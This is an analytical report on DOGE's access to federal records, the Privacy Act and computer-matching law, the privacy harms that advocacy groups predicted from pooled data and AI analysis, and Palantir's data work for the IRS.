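# Privacy and civil liberties groups on DOGE, data consolidation and AI analysis of federal records

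## What did the government want to do with federal records, and what does the law allow?

On January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending and modernise federal computer systems. The billionaire Elon Musk led it at first. Within weeks, DOGE agents were working inside the Treasury, the Social Security Administration, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM, the federal government's personnel office) and many other agencies, with access to records on tens of millions of people. In March, Trump ordered the agencies to share and combine their records. Privacy and civil liberties groups argued that much of this broke the law, and that the danger grew once officials used artificial intelligence to search and judge the records.

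Four groups appear often in the dispute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), founded in 1994, is a Washington research centre that also brings lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), based in San Francisco, litigates and campaigns on civil liberties in digital technology. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has fought constitutional cases since 1920. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a policy organisation in Washington. In *DOGE and Government Data Privacy* (2025), it counted fourteen lawsuits over DOGE's data access as of mid-March 2025. The plaintiffs were often unions and retiree groups whose members' records were at stake. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation, often represented them and also represents EPIC in its own suit.

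### The two executive orders

Two months before he took office, Trump described DOGE as a source of advice "from outside of Government", but the order he signed placed it inside. The White House's *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025) renamed the existing US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, put it under an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff and added a temporary organisation with an end date of July 4, 2026. Every agency head had to form a DOGE team of at least four employees, typically a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Agency heads must also give the US DOGE Service "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", software and IT systems, "to the maximum extent consistent with law". The DOGE Service must follow "rigorous data protection standards", which the order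 does not define.

The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), dated March 20, concerns data consolidation, which means combining records from different agencies or programmes so that officials can search or analyse them together. It gives access to any federal official whom the president or an agency head designates, for the purpose of finding waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads must authorise the "sharing and consolidation of unclassified agency records" within and between agencies. The Secretary of Labor gets "unfettered access" to all unemployment data and related payment records. The federal government is to have the same access to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held in third-party databases. Venzke (2025), writing for the ACLU in *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, interpreted that last provision as covering food assistance,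 Medicaid and public schools.

These commands also carry the "consistent with law" wording, which is a real limit because a president cannot repeal a statute by order. (A House Republican, Erin Houchin, introduced *H.R. 6749* (2025) in December to write the March order into law.) But a president can remove rules that rank below statutes. Trump overrode earlier executive orders that stood in the way of sharing and gave agency heads thirty days to rescind or modify guidance that did the same. He also told them to review their "system of records notices", the published descriptions of each database and of who may receive data from it. An agency can amend such a notice to widen the sharing that the Privacy Act permits.

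### The case for joining the data

The government's argument is strongest in its most mundane examples. In a March 2025 Fox News interview, which Rev transcribed as *Musk and DOGE on Bret Baier*, the DOGE agent Anthony Armstrong described a Small Business Administration loan to a nine-month-old baby. He explained that the agency had not checked the application against Social Security's birth dates. Musk thought the biggest vulnerability was that "these databases don't talk to each other".

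The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the March order cited $236 billion in improper payments for fiscal 2023 and blamed decades of restricted data access. In *Improper Payments*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, put the latest total, for fiscal 2025, at about $186 billion, of which $153 billion were overpayments. That total was $24 billion higher than the year before, largely because some programmes reported estimates that they had not reported then. It leaves out programmes that make no estimate, so the true amount may be higher. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags $186B in Improper Payments Across 64 Programs in FY 2025* explains that an improper payment is any payment that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. The total is therefore not a measure of theft, and it includes some $10 billion in underpayments.

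GAO also supports some of the remedy. It had urged Congress to make permanent a pilot in which Social Security shares its list of deaths with Do Not Pay, a Treasury system, and Trump signed a law doing so in February 2026. This is probably the best evidence for the government's view that separate databases cost money. But the statute covers sharing one list with one system, which is much less than "all unclassified agency records".

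Officials also said that sharing data was not new. In *DOGE aims to pool federal data, putting personal information at risk* (2025), Leland Dudek, then acting head of Social Security, told The Washington Post that the agency had long shared data with others to pay benefits correctly, and that sharing with DOGE was "a matter of common sense". Nobody seriously disputes that the agency has long shared data, but people disagree about how far that justifies sharing it with DOGE.

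The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has tried for years to replace a system for individual tax accounts that dates from the 1960s, and Government Executive's *Musk and DOGE make the case for their efficiency, tech work* (2025) noted that some of DOGE's technical goals might normally win support from both parties. The same article reported that DOGE agents had badly misread some of the data they found. One of them said that 40% of calls to Social Security about changing bank details came from fraudsters, but according to the agency, 40% of direct deposit fraud involved phone calls. DOGE agents also pointed to millions of people over 120 in the agency's records. Dudek replied that these records merely lacked a date of death and that the people in them were not necessarily receiving money. Musk worried that if Social Security wrongly lists a dead person as alive, a fraudster can use that person's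 Social Security number to claim benefits from another agency.

### Centralised and federated systems

There are two main ways to connect databases. Suppose an official wants to run Armstrong's check to find every loan applicant under 18.

In a centralised system, the Small Business Administration and the Social Security Administration both copy their files into one data store. The official runs a single query that matches the two files by Social Security number and returns the applicants with recent birth dates. The copies stay in the store, so the official can later look up which applicants receive disability benefits without going back to either agency.

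In a federated system, each agency keeps its own files. The official types the same question into one search tool, which sends the applicants' numbers to Social Security through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program request data from another. Social Security's system returns birth dates for those numbers only, and the tool assembles the list. Each agency can, at least in principle, limit or log others' requests.

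A thief who breaks into the federated tool does not automatically get every file. But if the tool has permission to search any record about anyone, an official using it can learn nearly as much as from a central database. The tool's permissions therefore matter at least as much as whether a central database exists.

The Washington Post reported in May 2025, citing unnamed government workers, that DOGE was racing to build a single centralised database. The White House responded that "every action taken is fully compliant with the law". Venzke preferred a narrower design, the National Secure Data Service. It grew out of the work of a federal commission that had rejected a permanent "clearinghouse". Under that plan, officials link data for one project at a time, keep each project's data separate and delete it when the work is done.

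### The Privacy Act

EPIC traces the Privacy Act to the Johnson administration's failed proposal, in the 1960s, for a national data bank of personal data. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) describes a Congress alarmed by Watergate and by COINTELPRO, a programme that illegally surveilled people whom officials deemed subversive. The Act's main sponsor, Senator Sam Ervin, concluded from Watergate that the law had to set "limits upon what the Government can know" about any citizen. Congress called computers "essential to the efficient operations of the Government" in the opening findings of the Privacy Act of 1974 (as amended), but warned that they had greatly magnified the possible harm to privacy.

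*The Privacy Act of 1974* bases its rules on the "system of records", which it defines as a group of records under an agency's control from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. A benefits file that clerks search by Social Security number qualifies, but a box of letters in date order does not, even if every letter has a name on it. The act protects citizens and lawful permanent residents, so people who are undocumented or on temporary visas generally have no claim under it.

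The act bars an agency from disclosing a record from such a system "to any person, or to another agency" without the written consent of the individual concerned. Much of the groups' case rests on the words "to another agency." Under the act, each agency is a separate holder of data, so a transfer from Social Security to Homeland Security is a disclosure, just as a transfer to a stranger would be.

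Congress then listed twelve exceptions, most of them narrow. Agencies may disclose records to the Census Bureau, the National Archives, Congress, GAO, credit reporting agencies in connection with debts, and statistical researchers in a form that doesn't identify anyone. They may also disclose records under a court order, in a health or safety emergency, or where freedom of information law requires it. They may disclose records for law enforcement only if the head of the requesting agency asks in writing and specifies the portion wanted and the enforcement activity. The dispute is about the other two exceptions.

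The first, the need-to-know exception, lets an agency show records to its own officers and employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". The DOGE teams fit this wording fairly well, since Trump had told each agency to hire its team or have people assigned to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)*, plaintiffs argued that nobody needs such broad access to improve efficiency, and some added that certain DOGE agents were not true employees of the agency. EFF (2026) made the second argument in a court brief about OPM, saying many DOGE agents were functionally employees of other agencies. The government answered that its people needed the systems to modernise them and uncover fraud. That answer is strong if "duties" means whatever a president assigns, but weak if "need" means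 that a smaller set of records would not do. Using this exception also frees an agency from its normal duty to keep an account of each disclosure, with its date and purpose, because Congress waived that duty for disclosures to an agency's own staff.

The other exception covers a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must list each routine use in its published notice, including its purpose and the kinds of users, and give the public thirty days to comment on a new one. It must also notify Congress and the White House budget office of significant changes, but it needs nobody's approval. EPIC's *The Privacy Act of 1974* argues that agencies have exploited this exception to get around the limits on sharing. The review of notices in the March order therefore targeted the one exception that agencies can expand on their own,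 and the main limit on it is the requirement that uses be "compatible" with the original purpose.

An agency still has other duties when the law permits it to disclose records. It must maintain "appropriate administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" against anticipated threats to its records, so it can violate this duty even if nobody has stolen any. If it uses records to make decisions about people, it must keep them accurate enough for those decisions to be fair.

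The Privacy Act is weakest on enforcement. A court can order an agency to correct a record or to show it to the person concerned. For an unlawful disclosure, the act provides only for damages and, in some cases, a misdemeanour charge with a fine of up to $5,000. A person who proves actual damage from an intentional or wilful violation receives at least $1,000. Plaintiffs who wanted to stop the access itself therefore also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful actions by federal agencies.

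### The rules on computer matching

The *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988* sets out how agencies may compare databases to check who qualifies for federal benefits, including loans to individuals, or to recover payments. The two agencies must first sign a written agreement that states the legal authority, the data fields, the rough number of records and a specific estimate of savings. Each agency's Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials, reviews the agreement and normally requires a cost-benefit analysis. Congress receives a copy, and the match cannot begin until thirty days later. The agreement lasts at most eighteen months and can be renewed once, for up to a year.

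An agency cannot take away someone's benefits on the basis of a match alone. In general it must first verify the result independently, tell the person what it found and allow time, usually thirty days, to contest it. These steps are slow, and a DOGE engineer might fairly call them a reason why fraud goes undetected. But Congress has since exempted from the matching procedure those matches that the Department of Health and Human Services runs to combat fraud, waste and abuse. By GAO's figures, that department's Medicare and Medicaid programmes account for about half of all estimated improper payments. The ban on disclosure still applies to the exempted matches.

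The matching rules cover only benefits and federal payrolls, so they generally do not apply when officials compare records to find people for deportation. Only the act's other limits apply to those comparisons.

The groups often cite the final clause of the 1988 act, under which nothing in the act authorises a "national data bank" that combines, merges or links information from other agencies' systems, or "the direct linking of computerized systems of records". Congress thus had both the centralised and the federated design in mind. But the clause withholds authority for these designs without forbidding them, so an agency that finds authority in another law can argue that the clause does not apply.

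### Tax records and privacy assessments

Tax records have stricter protection. Section 6103 of the tax code bars federal and state employees from disclosing tax returns and "return information" unless an exception in the code applies. The exceptions include certain requests from the president and from the chairs of the two congressional tax committees. Only Congress can add an exception; the IRS cannot create one by publishing a notice, as it could with a routine use under the Privacy Act. Violations of section 6103 can bring civil and criminal penalties. Venzke connects the privacy laws of that era to President Nixon's use of tax data against political opponents.

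The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to write a privacy impact assessment before it develops or deploys technology that handles identifiable personal information, or starts to collect such information from ten or more members of the public. The assessment describes what the agency will collect and why, how it will use and secure the information, and who it will share it with. The requirement is procedural, so a bad assessment does not by itself stop a project, but the agency must meet it no matter who will use the system or how good their reasons are.

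## What harm did the groups expect from pooling the records and analysing them with AI?

An agency can break the Privacy Act without hurting anyone, so the groups also had to explain how joining the records would cause harm. They warned of dossiers on individuals, new uses for old data, misuse by insiders, hacking, mistaken matches and lost trust. They thought AI made several of these problems worse.

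### Dossiers and new uses for old data

The government already holds this data, but joining the files would let one official find out more about a person. A tax examiner sees a person's income and a Medicare clerk sees a diagnosis, but neither normally sees both. Venzke argued that consolidation would give officials "hundreds of data points on every individual", far beyond what their jobs require, and chose examples to worry people of different politics. FBI agents could get face scans from the airport programme TSA PreCheck for a frivolous investigation, and political appointees could look up donations to civil rights or Second Amendment groups in tax records. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that federal files also include the addresses of domestic violence survivors. EPIC argued more generally that a government body gains more control over people as it learns more about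 them.

But an honest official also needs to compare records from different files to catch cases like the loan to the nine-month-old. The White House can add that its orders require officials to obey the law. Venzke replied that courts may not rule until weeks or months after agencies have combined the data, and that future presidents of both parties will inherit the combined data. His second point is probably stronger, because people can accept it whatever they think of Trump.

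One harm the groups expected was that officials would use data for a different purpose from the one people gave it for. In an essay on consolidation, EFF imagined officials weighing a scientist's research topic, taken from grant records, when deciding whether to renew a passport. Kornfield, Rein and Natanson (2025) reported a real case in The Washington Post. In April 2025, the Social Security Administration added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its Death Master File, the list of deaths that it shares with other agencies and that banks and employers rely on. Homeland Security had asked for this, and administration officials said the aim was to pressure the immigrants to leave the country. Dozens of them went to local offices, which reinstated their numbers.

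Jeremiah Schofield, a former Social Security official, later described discussions of a much larger plan to mark 2.7 million people as dead. According to FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026), Commissioner Frank Bisignano told Congress in June 2026 that the agency had not marked any living people as dead "from the day I've been here". This does not contradict the Post's report, because Dudek was still running the agency in April 2025.

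Some new uses of records are beneficial. Social Security collects death reports to run its own programmes, but a pilot that let the Treasury use them recovered more than $31 million in payments to dead people within five months (Fortune, 2025). Taken literally, EFF's principle that agencies should use records "only for the purpose they were collected" would rule out the pilot. According to MeriTalk (2026), CDT made a more careful argument in its July 2026 report, *What Is a Database?*, that the risk rises as the new use gets further from the original one. By that standard, stopping payments to the dead, which is fairly close to a benefits agency's usual work, is much less risky than declaring living people dead to make them emigrate.

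### Insiders and hackers

Venzke's examples of insider abuse include a police officer who agreed to search a state database in exchange for $5,000, in a case that reached the Supreme Court, and officials who looked up former romantic partners. The examples show that some people with access to a database will abuse it, and consolidation gives each of them more records to look at. They do not show that consolidation causes misuse, because these people abused databases that already existed.

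Controls such as vetting staff, limiting their permissions and logging their searches did not always work in 2025. CDT's list of reported incidents includes one in which a DOGE agent, Marko Elez, "mistakenly" received permission to edit part of the Treasury's payment system. At Social Security, only 40 to 50 closely vetted employees can write directly into the death file, but one employee told Kornfield and colleagues that someone without that permission had added the immigrants. The Education Department said that its own DOGE agents were federal employees with the necessary clearances and background checks.

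CDT also warned that pooling records could expose more data to hackers. If agencies share a central store, a hacker who breaks into one agency may be able to use its access to reach data from all the others. A federated system has no central store, but the agency that collected the data loses some control over how well the recipient protects it. Each additional access point also creates another chance of human error.

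A consolidated system might not be well defended. Venzke cited GAO's finding that agencies varied in how well they secured cloud services, on which such a system would depend, and warned that hurrying would make mistakes more likely. This argument is partly about speed, and a slower project with outside testing would address much of it. The present arrangement is arguably unsafe too, since foreign hackers have already targeted OPM, a single agency, and one well-defended store might be safer than dozens of neglected ones.

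### Matching the wrong records

The IRS might have a record for John Henry Doe, Social Security one for John H. Doe and a state Medicaid office one for John Doe. Before anyone can join these records, a program has to determine whether they belong to the same man, a step computer scientists call entity resolution. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, Social Security accepts outside data if the details match its own exactly or differ within certain tolerances. The agency will miss genuine matches if the tolerances are too strict, and may attach a stranger's prison record to a pensioner's file if they are too loose.

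Venzke gave three main cases of such projects going wrong:

- In 2024, an IRS data tool reported incorrect income information for roughly 15% of federal student aid applications, which affected how much aid students received.
- California froze or delayed unemployment support for millions of people, often because of faulty matching. The causes included typos, nicknames, inconsistent hyphens and names too long for the database.
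- Tennessee wrongly ended Medicaid support for thousands of families, often because a move to a new eligibility system had put them in the wrong category.

Only California's case clearly involved mistaking one person for another. In the student aid case, the tool may have found the right family but reported the wrong numbers, and Tennessee's errors came from moving records between systems. The cases support the broader claim that joining government data often fails in ways that cost people money. But Social Security already has over 3,400 data-exchange agreements, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2026) concluded that better criteria would let the agency verify more matches. This suggests that agencies can reduce these errors if they take the time.

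People can also misread records that a computer has matched correctly. Musk repeatedly claimed that as many as 20 million people over 100 were receiving Social Security. In *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), the SSA Office of the Inspector General had already found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death, but only about 44,000 of them were receiving payments. That is believable, since the Census Bureau estimated that the country had about 86,000 residents aged 100 or older.

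Venzke blamed DOGE's mistake on old code and the way it calculates missing dates. The auditors' simpler explanation was that most of the people in the strange records died decades ago, before electronic reporting, and that the agency probably never received or recorded news of their deaths. Musk was wrong about the payments, but the incomplete death data was a real weakness. The auditors found that over five years, employers and workers had reported about $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older, and that one number appeared on 405 wage reports.

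DOGE and Social Security then tried to fix the records in bulk. Kornfield and colleagues found that the agency had added more than 10 million people to the death file since early March 2025, assuming they were dead without clear evidence for each one. EPIC made a much stronger claim, accusing the administration of "wrongly declaring over 4 million still-living people dead".

EPIC's figure is almost certainly wrong. It may come from Rennie Glasgow, a Social Security employee and union official, who said in The Daily Beast's *Musk Goons Purged Living U.S. Citizens from Social Security* that DOGE agents had marked about 4 million people as dead without being sure they were dead. He did not say that all 4 million were alive. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), the agency said it had posted 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and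 found 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, to be incorrect.

This count comes from the agency, covers only the errors the agency has found, and is hard to reconcile with the Post's 10 million. But about 7.3 million of the people in the bulk update had recorded birth dates before March 1905, so very few of them can be alive. Social Security had earlier acknowledged about 600 mistaken listings a month, or about 7,200 a year. If the two counts are comparable, 2025 was considerably worse than usual, but by thousands of people, not millions.

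The harm to those thousands is serious. Banks close their accounts, Medicare stops paying, and they often lose their credit history. The agency had listed Richard VanMetter, a retired physicist, before the bulk update began. He found out when his card failed as he tried to buy a $6 sandwich, and months later he was still trying to recover his pension payments.

### Lost trust

EFF also argued that people who fear what agencies will do with their information will stop asking for help. CDT made the same argument about filing taxes, according to StateScoop's *Governments must consider risks to privacy, civil rights before consolidating data*. Unlike the other harms, this one can occur even if no official ever misuses a record, because an immigrant who believes that a tax return will lead to deportation has a reason not to file.

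EFF did not estimate how many people would stay away from government programs, and many people depend on them. A retiree who lives on Social Security, for example, will probably keep claiming it. Defenders of consolidation could also say that fraud damages trust and that the groups' own warnings frighten people. This argument has some merit, and it is a good reason for EPIC to correct the 4 million figure.

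### What DOGE reportedly did with AI

Reports of DOGE's AI use in 2025 range from sworn admissions to unconfirmed rumours. The best-documented case concerned grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, though the privacy of personal records was not the main issue. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reported that DOGE agents admitted in depositions that they had used ChatGPT to search for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reported that the agents also acknowledged they had not examined the applications. The government ended more than 1,400 grants, according to ACLS (2026), a scholarly organisation that sued. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the terminations unconstitutional and permanently blocked them.

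DOGE used an AI tool to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica obtained the tool's code and its prompts (the instructions given to the AI model). Experts found many flaws, including a reliance on older general-purpose models that did not suit the task. Sahil Lavingia, who wrote the tool, admitted that "mistakes were made".

The evidence about the Education Department is weaker but still fairly strong. Two unnamed people told The Washington Post that DOGE agents had used AI on the department's spending data, from contracts to work trips, and that the data identified people who managed grants. In the article, which the Daily Herald also ran as *Elon Musk's DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI*, a department spokesperson said nothing "inappropriate or nefarious" was happening but did not deny the use of AI.

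The Post also had a recording from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and technology. In it, Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla employee, told staff that their group would be a "centralized place" for contracts so that AI could analyse them. Venzke cited a report that an official at the agency had called privacy laws a "roadblock" and said an "AI-first strategy" needed a central data repository. The recording shows the plan for contracts, but it is less clear how far the agency carried out the wider plan. Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of DOGE* made the same point about AI plans across the government.

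In February 2025, OPM told federal workers to send an email listing, in about five bullet points, what they had done that week. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cites three unnamed sources who said that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would read the replies and judge whether each job was necessary. Musk denied this, according to Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses*. The sources described a plan, so their account does not establish that AI ever judged anyone's job this way.

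A warning that AI is monitoring messages could silence staff even if the software does not exist. Two people told Reuters that Trump appointees had warned managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk (*Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*). Reuters could not confirm that any such system was running. The EPA said that it was considering AI for efficiency but did not directly address surveillance. In a separate statement, carried in Reader Supported News' *Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI to Spy*, it denied monitoring calls or meetings, but the denial did not cover written messages. EPIC (2025) requested records from the EPA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and DOGE.

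### Why the groups thought AI raised the stakes

A person can read only so many files, which used to protect privacy in a crude way. AI removes most of that limit. It can also make up facts or match the wrong people, and CDT worried that nobody would be able to see how it had reached a decision. House Speaker Mike Johnson, repeating what Musk had told him, said that "the data doesn't lie", but the records listing people as 120 years old are a fair reason to doubt this.

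CDT asked in March 2025 whether anyone had tested DOGE's tools for these tasks, and how people could get errors corrected. These questions matter more than the quality of the model. A worker who loses a job because of a bad AI summary will still need to know why, and whom to ask for a review, even once better models resolve ProPublica's complaint about outdated ones.

The groups also worried about vendors. If an agency sends records to an AI company's servers, the company holds a copy that hackers can steal. CDT also asked whether anyone had used the data to train AI. The Washington Post's *DOGE's grab of personal data stokes privacy and security fears* (2025) reported that several lawyers opposing DOGE said fraud detection could be a valid reason for access, and that using AI may be legal if the programs are in-house and closely guarded. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that using AI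 still raised the chances of inappropriate access.

A hypothetical tool illustrates the worry about accuracy. It checks 100 million records, of which 100,000 (1 in 1,000) are fraudulent and 99.9 million are honest. It catches 95% of the fraudulent records and wrongly flags a small share of the honest ones.

| Honest records wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Fraudsters flagged | Innocent share of all flags |
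|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 999,000 | 95,000 | about 91% |
| 0.01% | 9,990 | 95,000 | about 10% |

Even with a 1% error rate, about nine in ten of the people the tool flags have done nothing wrong, because honest people vastly outnumber fraudsters. If the error rate falls to 0.01%, most flags are correct, but the tool still flags nearly 10,000 innocent people. The argument therefore depends heavily on an error rate that outsiders usually don't know.

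The harm also depends on what officials do with a flag. If a trained person checks each case before anyone loses a benefit, the main harm from a false flag is lost time. At an hour per case, checking the less accurate tool's flags would keep about 550 people busy for a year. The matching rules already require such a check for many benefits, but they do not cover deportation. A check also helps only if the reviewer looks at the evidence, which DOGE's agents did not do with the humanities grants.

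AI could be valuable for helping investigators decide which records to check first. CDT accepted that it can improve record matching and data analysis. A tool could, for example, put the Social Security number with 405 wage reports at the top of an investigator's list, and nobody would need to cut off a payment based on that ranking alone. But the Treasury recovered its $31 million by checking payments against a list of deaths, so some of the savings may need only good data and an ordinary comparison.

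### What the groups would allow instead

The ACLU and CDT both accept that agencies sometimes need to link data. Venzke prefers the National Secure Data Service, a model the National Science Foundation is already piloting. It would remove names and other identifiers, publish an inventory of approved links and have a public steering committee. This design suits research well, for example on whether a training programme raises wages. It is much less useful for finding individuals who are cheating, because investigators need to know who they are, so it answers only part of the government's case.

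CDT's July 2026 safeguards fit fraud detection better. Agencies would define the purpose of any sharing, use as little data as possible and set clear rules for access. They would also create a way to find and correct errors, put AI systems under cross-agency oversight and judge whether the risks outweigh the benefits. A limited death-record check could meet these requirements. Agencies would struggle to define a purpose for "unfettered access" to every state programme's data, as the first safeguard requires.

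EPIC and EFF put more weight on the limits that Congress has already set, and EPIC wants Congress to strengthen the Privacy Act. This is a difference of emphasis, since Venzke also makes legal arguments and EFF accepts disclosures that agencies need for the original purpose. But it affects how the groups respond when Congress wants more sharing. After the House passed anti-fraud bills in June 2026, EPIC's Abigail Kunkler called them "the DOGE playbook" in FedScoop's *Fraud-focused bills passed by House follow 'DOGE playbook,' privacy experts warn* (2026), and said that Congress had rejected such data banks in other contexts. If Congress authorises them, EPIC will lose part of its legal argument and have to rely more on the harms themselves.

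## What was done with tax records, and what was Palantir's part?

In 2025 the IRS began building an API to make its closely protected tax records easier to access, and hired the data company Palantir to help. It also agreed to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. People often confuse the two projects. The API has so far led to contracts and a lot of suspicion, and courts have ruled against the IRS over its agreement with ICE.

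### The "mega API"

In April 2025, the technology magazine WIRED reported that DOGE was planning a "hackathon", a short collaborative programming event, at the IRS. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *Elon Musk’s DOGE aims to hack the IRS* (2025), DOGE wanted dozens of IRS engineers to come to Washington and build a "mega API" that would move data from the agency's separate systems onto one cloud platform, the new "read center" for IRS data. According to heise online's *Hackathon*, WIRED later reported that a handful of Palantir staff were working on the project with DOGE and the IRS engineers, and that Palantir's Foundry software might become the means of accessing the data.

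Palantir sells software for combining and analysing data. Peter Thiel, a Trump ally, co-founded the company, which became known for its military and intelligence work before it won many civilian customers.

Suppose one IRS system stores a woman's wage reports under "SSN", another stores her payments under "TIN" (taxpayer identification number), and a third stores her letters under an account number. Engineers using Foundry first create a map, called an ontology, which records that all three labels refer to the same taxpayer. A program can then retrieve all her records with one request, without having to specify where each is stored or what label the old system used.

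This can work as a federated system, without copying the records into one file. With broad enough permissions, it can still give the same access as a central database. heise online warned that an intruder would need to crack only one API to access everything. It cited the security researcher Lilith Wittmann, who accessed online casino players' identity cards and bank documents through a badly secured API.

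The contracts are more modest than the plan WIRED described. In April 2025, the IRS gave Palantir $1.5 million, without competition, to finish mapping the agency's data within three months, according to OrangeSlices AI's *IRS extends Palantir contract to finalize Data Ontology Mapping of IRS Infrastructure*. In September, after open competition, it awarded the company up to $14,244,449 for a year's work on a "unified" API. The contract record on HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, describes a "semantic layer" that standardises data across the agency. That description fits a layer on top of the existing databases but doesn't rule out the single cloud platform WIRED described.

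The Treasury announced the deal openly. The House Ways and Means Committee (2025) listed it with contracts for online taxpayer accounts and for getting rid of paper. The Treasury said it wanted a common API layer for software development, automated workflows and data analysis. FedScoop reported GAO's finding that the IRS had paused its modernisation programmes in March 2025, then cut 23 technology initiatives to nine and kept the unified API project.

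The technology news site 404 Media obtained more of the paperwork through a freedom of information request. Its article *Here is the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS* reports that the API will use Foundry and make IRS data "easily accessible to any app". According to the documents, the API is needed because data systems have become too complex and separate. "Any app" is alarmingly broad, but it refers to software that the IRS chooses to connect and does not by itself give another agency access.

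It is unclear how far the work has progressed. In May 2026, 404 Media still described the API in the future tense, and neither Palantir nor the Treasury answered its questions. The one-year contract was due to end in September 2026, so the IRS may have a working system by now, but the contract papers show only what the agency ordered.

### Palantir's older system for tax crime

Palantir was joining tax data to other records long before DOGE existed. The IRS's criminal investigators have used its Lead and Case Analytics platform since 2018. The agency has paid more than $130 million for it, about nine times the maximum value of the API contract. The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* (2026) describes the platform, based on contract records obtained by American Oversight, a non-profit watchdog. The platform combines tax returns with health insurance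 data collected under the Affordable Care Act, bank statements, cryptocurrency wallets and everything available from the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Investigators can also map who called, texted or emailed whom, and use internet addresses to find new links between suspects.

The platform began under Trump's first administration and grew under Biden's. Its stated purpose, catching tax fraud and money laundering, is close to the reason the IRS holds tax returns. The investigators needed such a system. According to 404 Media, they had no central way to manage cases and kept evidence in Windows folders and locked filing cabinets.

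The safety of a system like this depends on who chooses its targets. The Intercept cited an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the criminal investigators had sharply cut back their pursuit of tax cheats and turned toward "left-leaning groups". American Oversight's director, Chioma Chukwu, argued that the question is "who it will be used against". If the Journal's report is right, this is a stronger reason to worry than anything in the API contract, because the platform already works and holds the data.

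### Was Palantir building a "master database"?

The charge that Palantir was combining records from across the government emerged in the spring of 2025. 404 Media published details from internal Palantir messages about a six-month project to help ICE find people flagged for deportation. WIRED then reported that DOGE was building a master database to track immigrants, probably on Palantir software, and CNN reported that Palantir was involved. Representative Gerry Connolly, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, wrote that a whistleblower had described a "master database" drawing on Social Security, the IRS and the Department of Health and Human Services. According to House Oversight Democrats (2025), he also asked in May for an investigation of the hackathon and the agreement with ICE.

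At the end of that month, The New York Times reported that Palantir would have a central role in a White House plan to share more data between agencies, and raised the possibility that Trump might compile a master list of personal information on Americans. Ten Democratic members of Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden, then wrote to the company. In their letter, posted on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2025), they said that the administration was amassing data for a searchable "mega-database", and that hiring Palantir to help "blatantly violates" the Privacy Act's rules on notice and transparency. They also reminded the company that the act's criminal penalties can apply to contractors and their employees. They relied on the Times for their account of the database, so the letter adds legal argument and political weight to the report but does not confirm it.

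EFF wrote that the administration was consolidating the government's information into a "super database" and had hired Palantir to fuse data from several agencies.

Palantir denied the charge from the start. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, called the Times report "ridiculous shit" on CNBC, according to The Intercept (2025), and the company called the article "blatantly untrue" in a statement reproduced by Israel Hayom (2025). In its fullest denial, a March 2026 letter to EFF, Palantir (2026) wrote that it was not working on any master database across federal departments, had not proposed one and had not been asked to consider one. It said that each customer's copy of the software is legally and technically separate, that a permanent log records what users do, and that departments share data under data-sharing agreements and the Privacy Act.

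In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the plaintiffs alleged that the IRS had adopted a general policy of consolidating taxpayer data and sharing it widely. They pointed to a contractor who had started out on a tool to help customer service staff look up basic details and was later building a "single, unified database" of taxpayer information inside the IRS. The IRS denied having such a policy. The judge found the allegation plausible enough for the case to continue, but did not decide whether it was true.

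EFF replied to Palantir that it had "never claimed" the company was building a single centralised database. This is narrowly accurate, because its earlier essay accused the administration of building the super database and named Palantir only as a contractor. Readers could understandably miss the difference. EFF's real objection is that an ICE agent can search many databases through one screen, so it hardly matters to the agent where the records are stored.

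Palantir's own letter partly supports this. In it, the company acknowledges that ELITE, a tool that finds the likely addresses of people ICE wants to deport, can combine Homeland Security records with "limited data" from other departments. Palantir says ICE uses the tool to look for specific people, such as those with final deportation orders. EFF pointed to sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used it to decide where to carry out sweeps, and that its data included Medicaid information. EFF also cited a leaked user guide with instructions for switching off the filters and displaying every target. The testimony is good evidence of how some agents used the tool, but it doesn't settle whether ICE had a lawful basis for obtaining the data.

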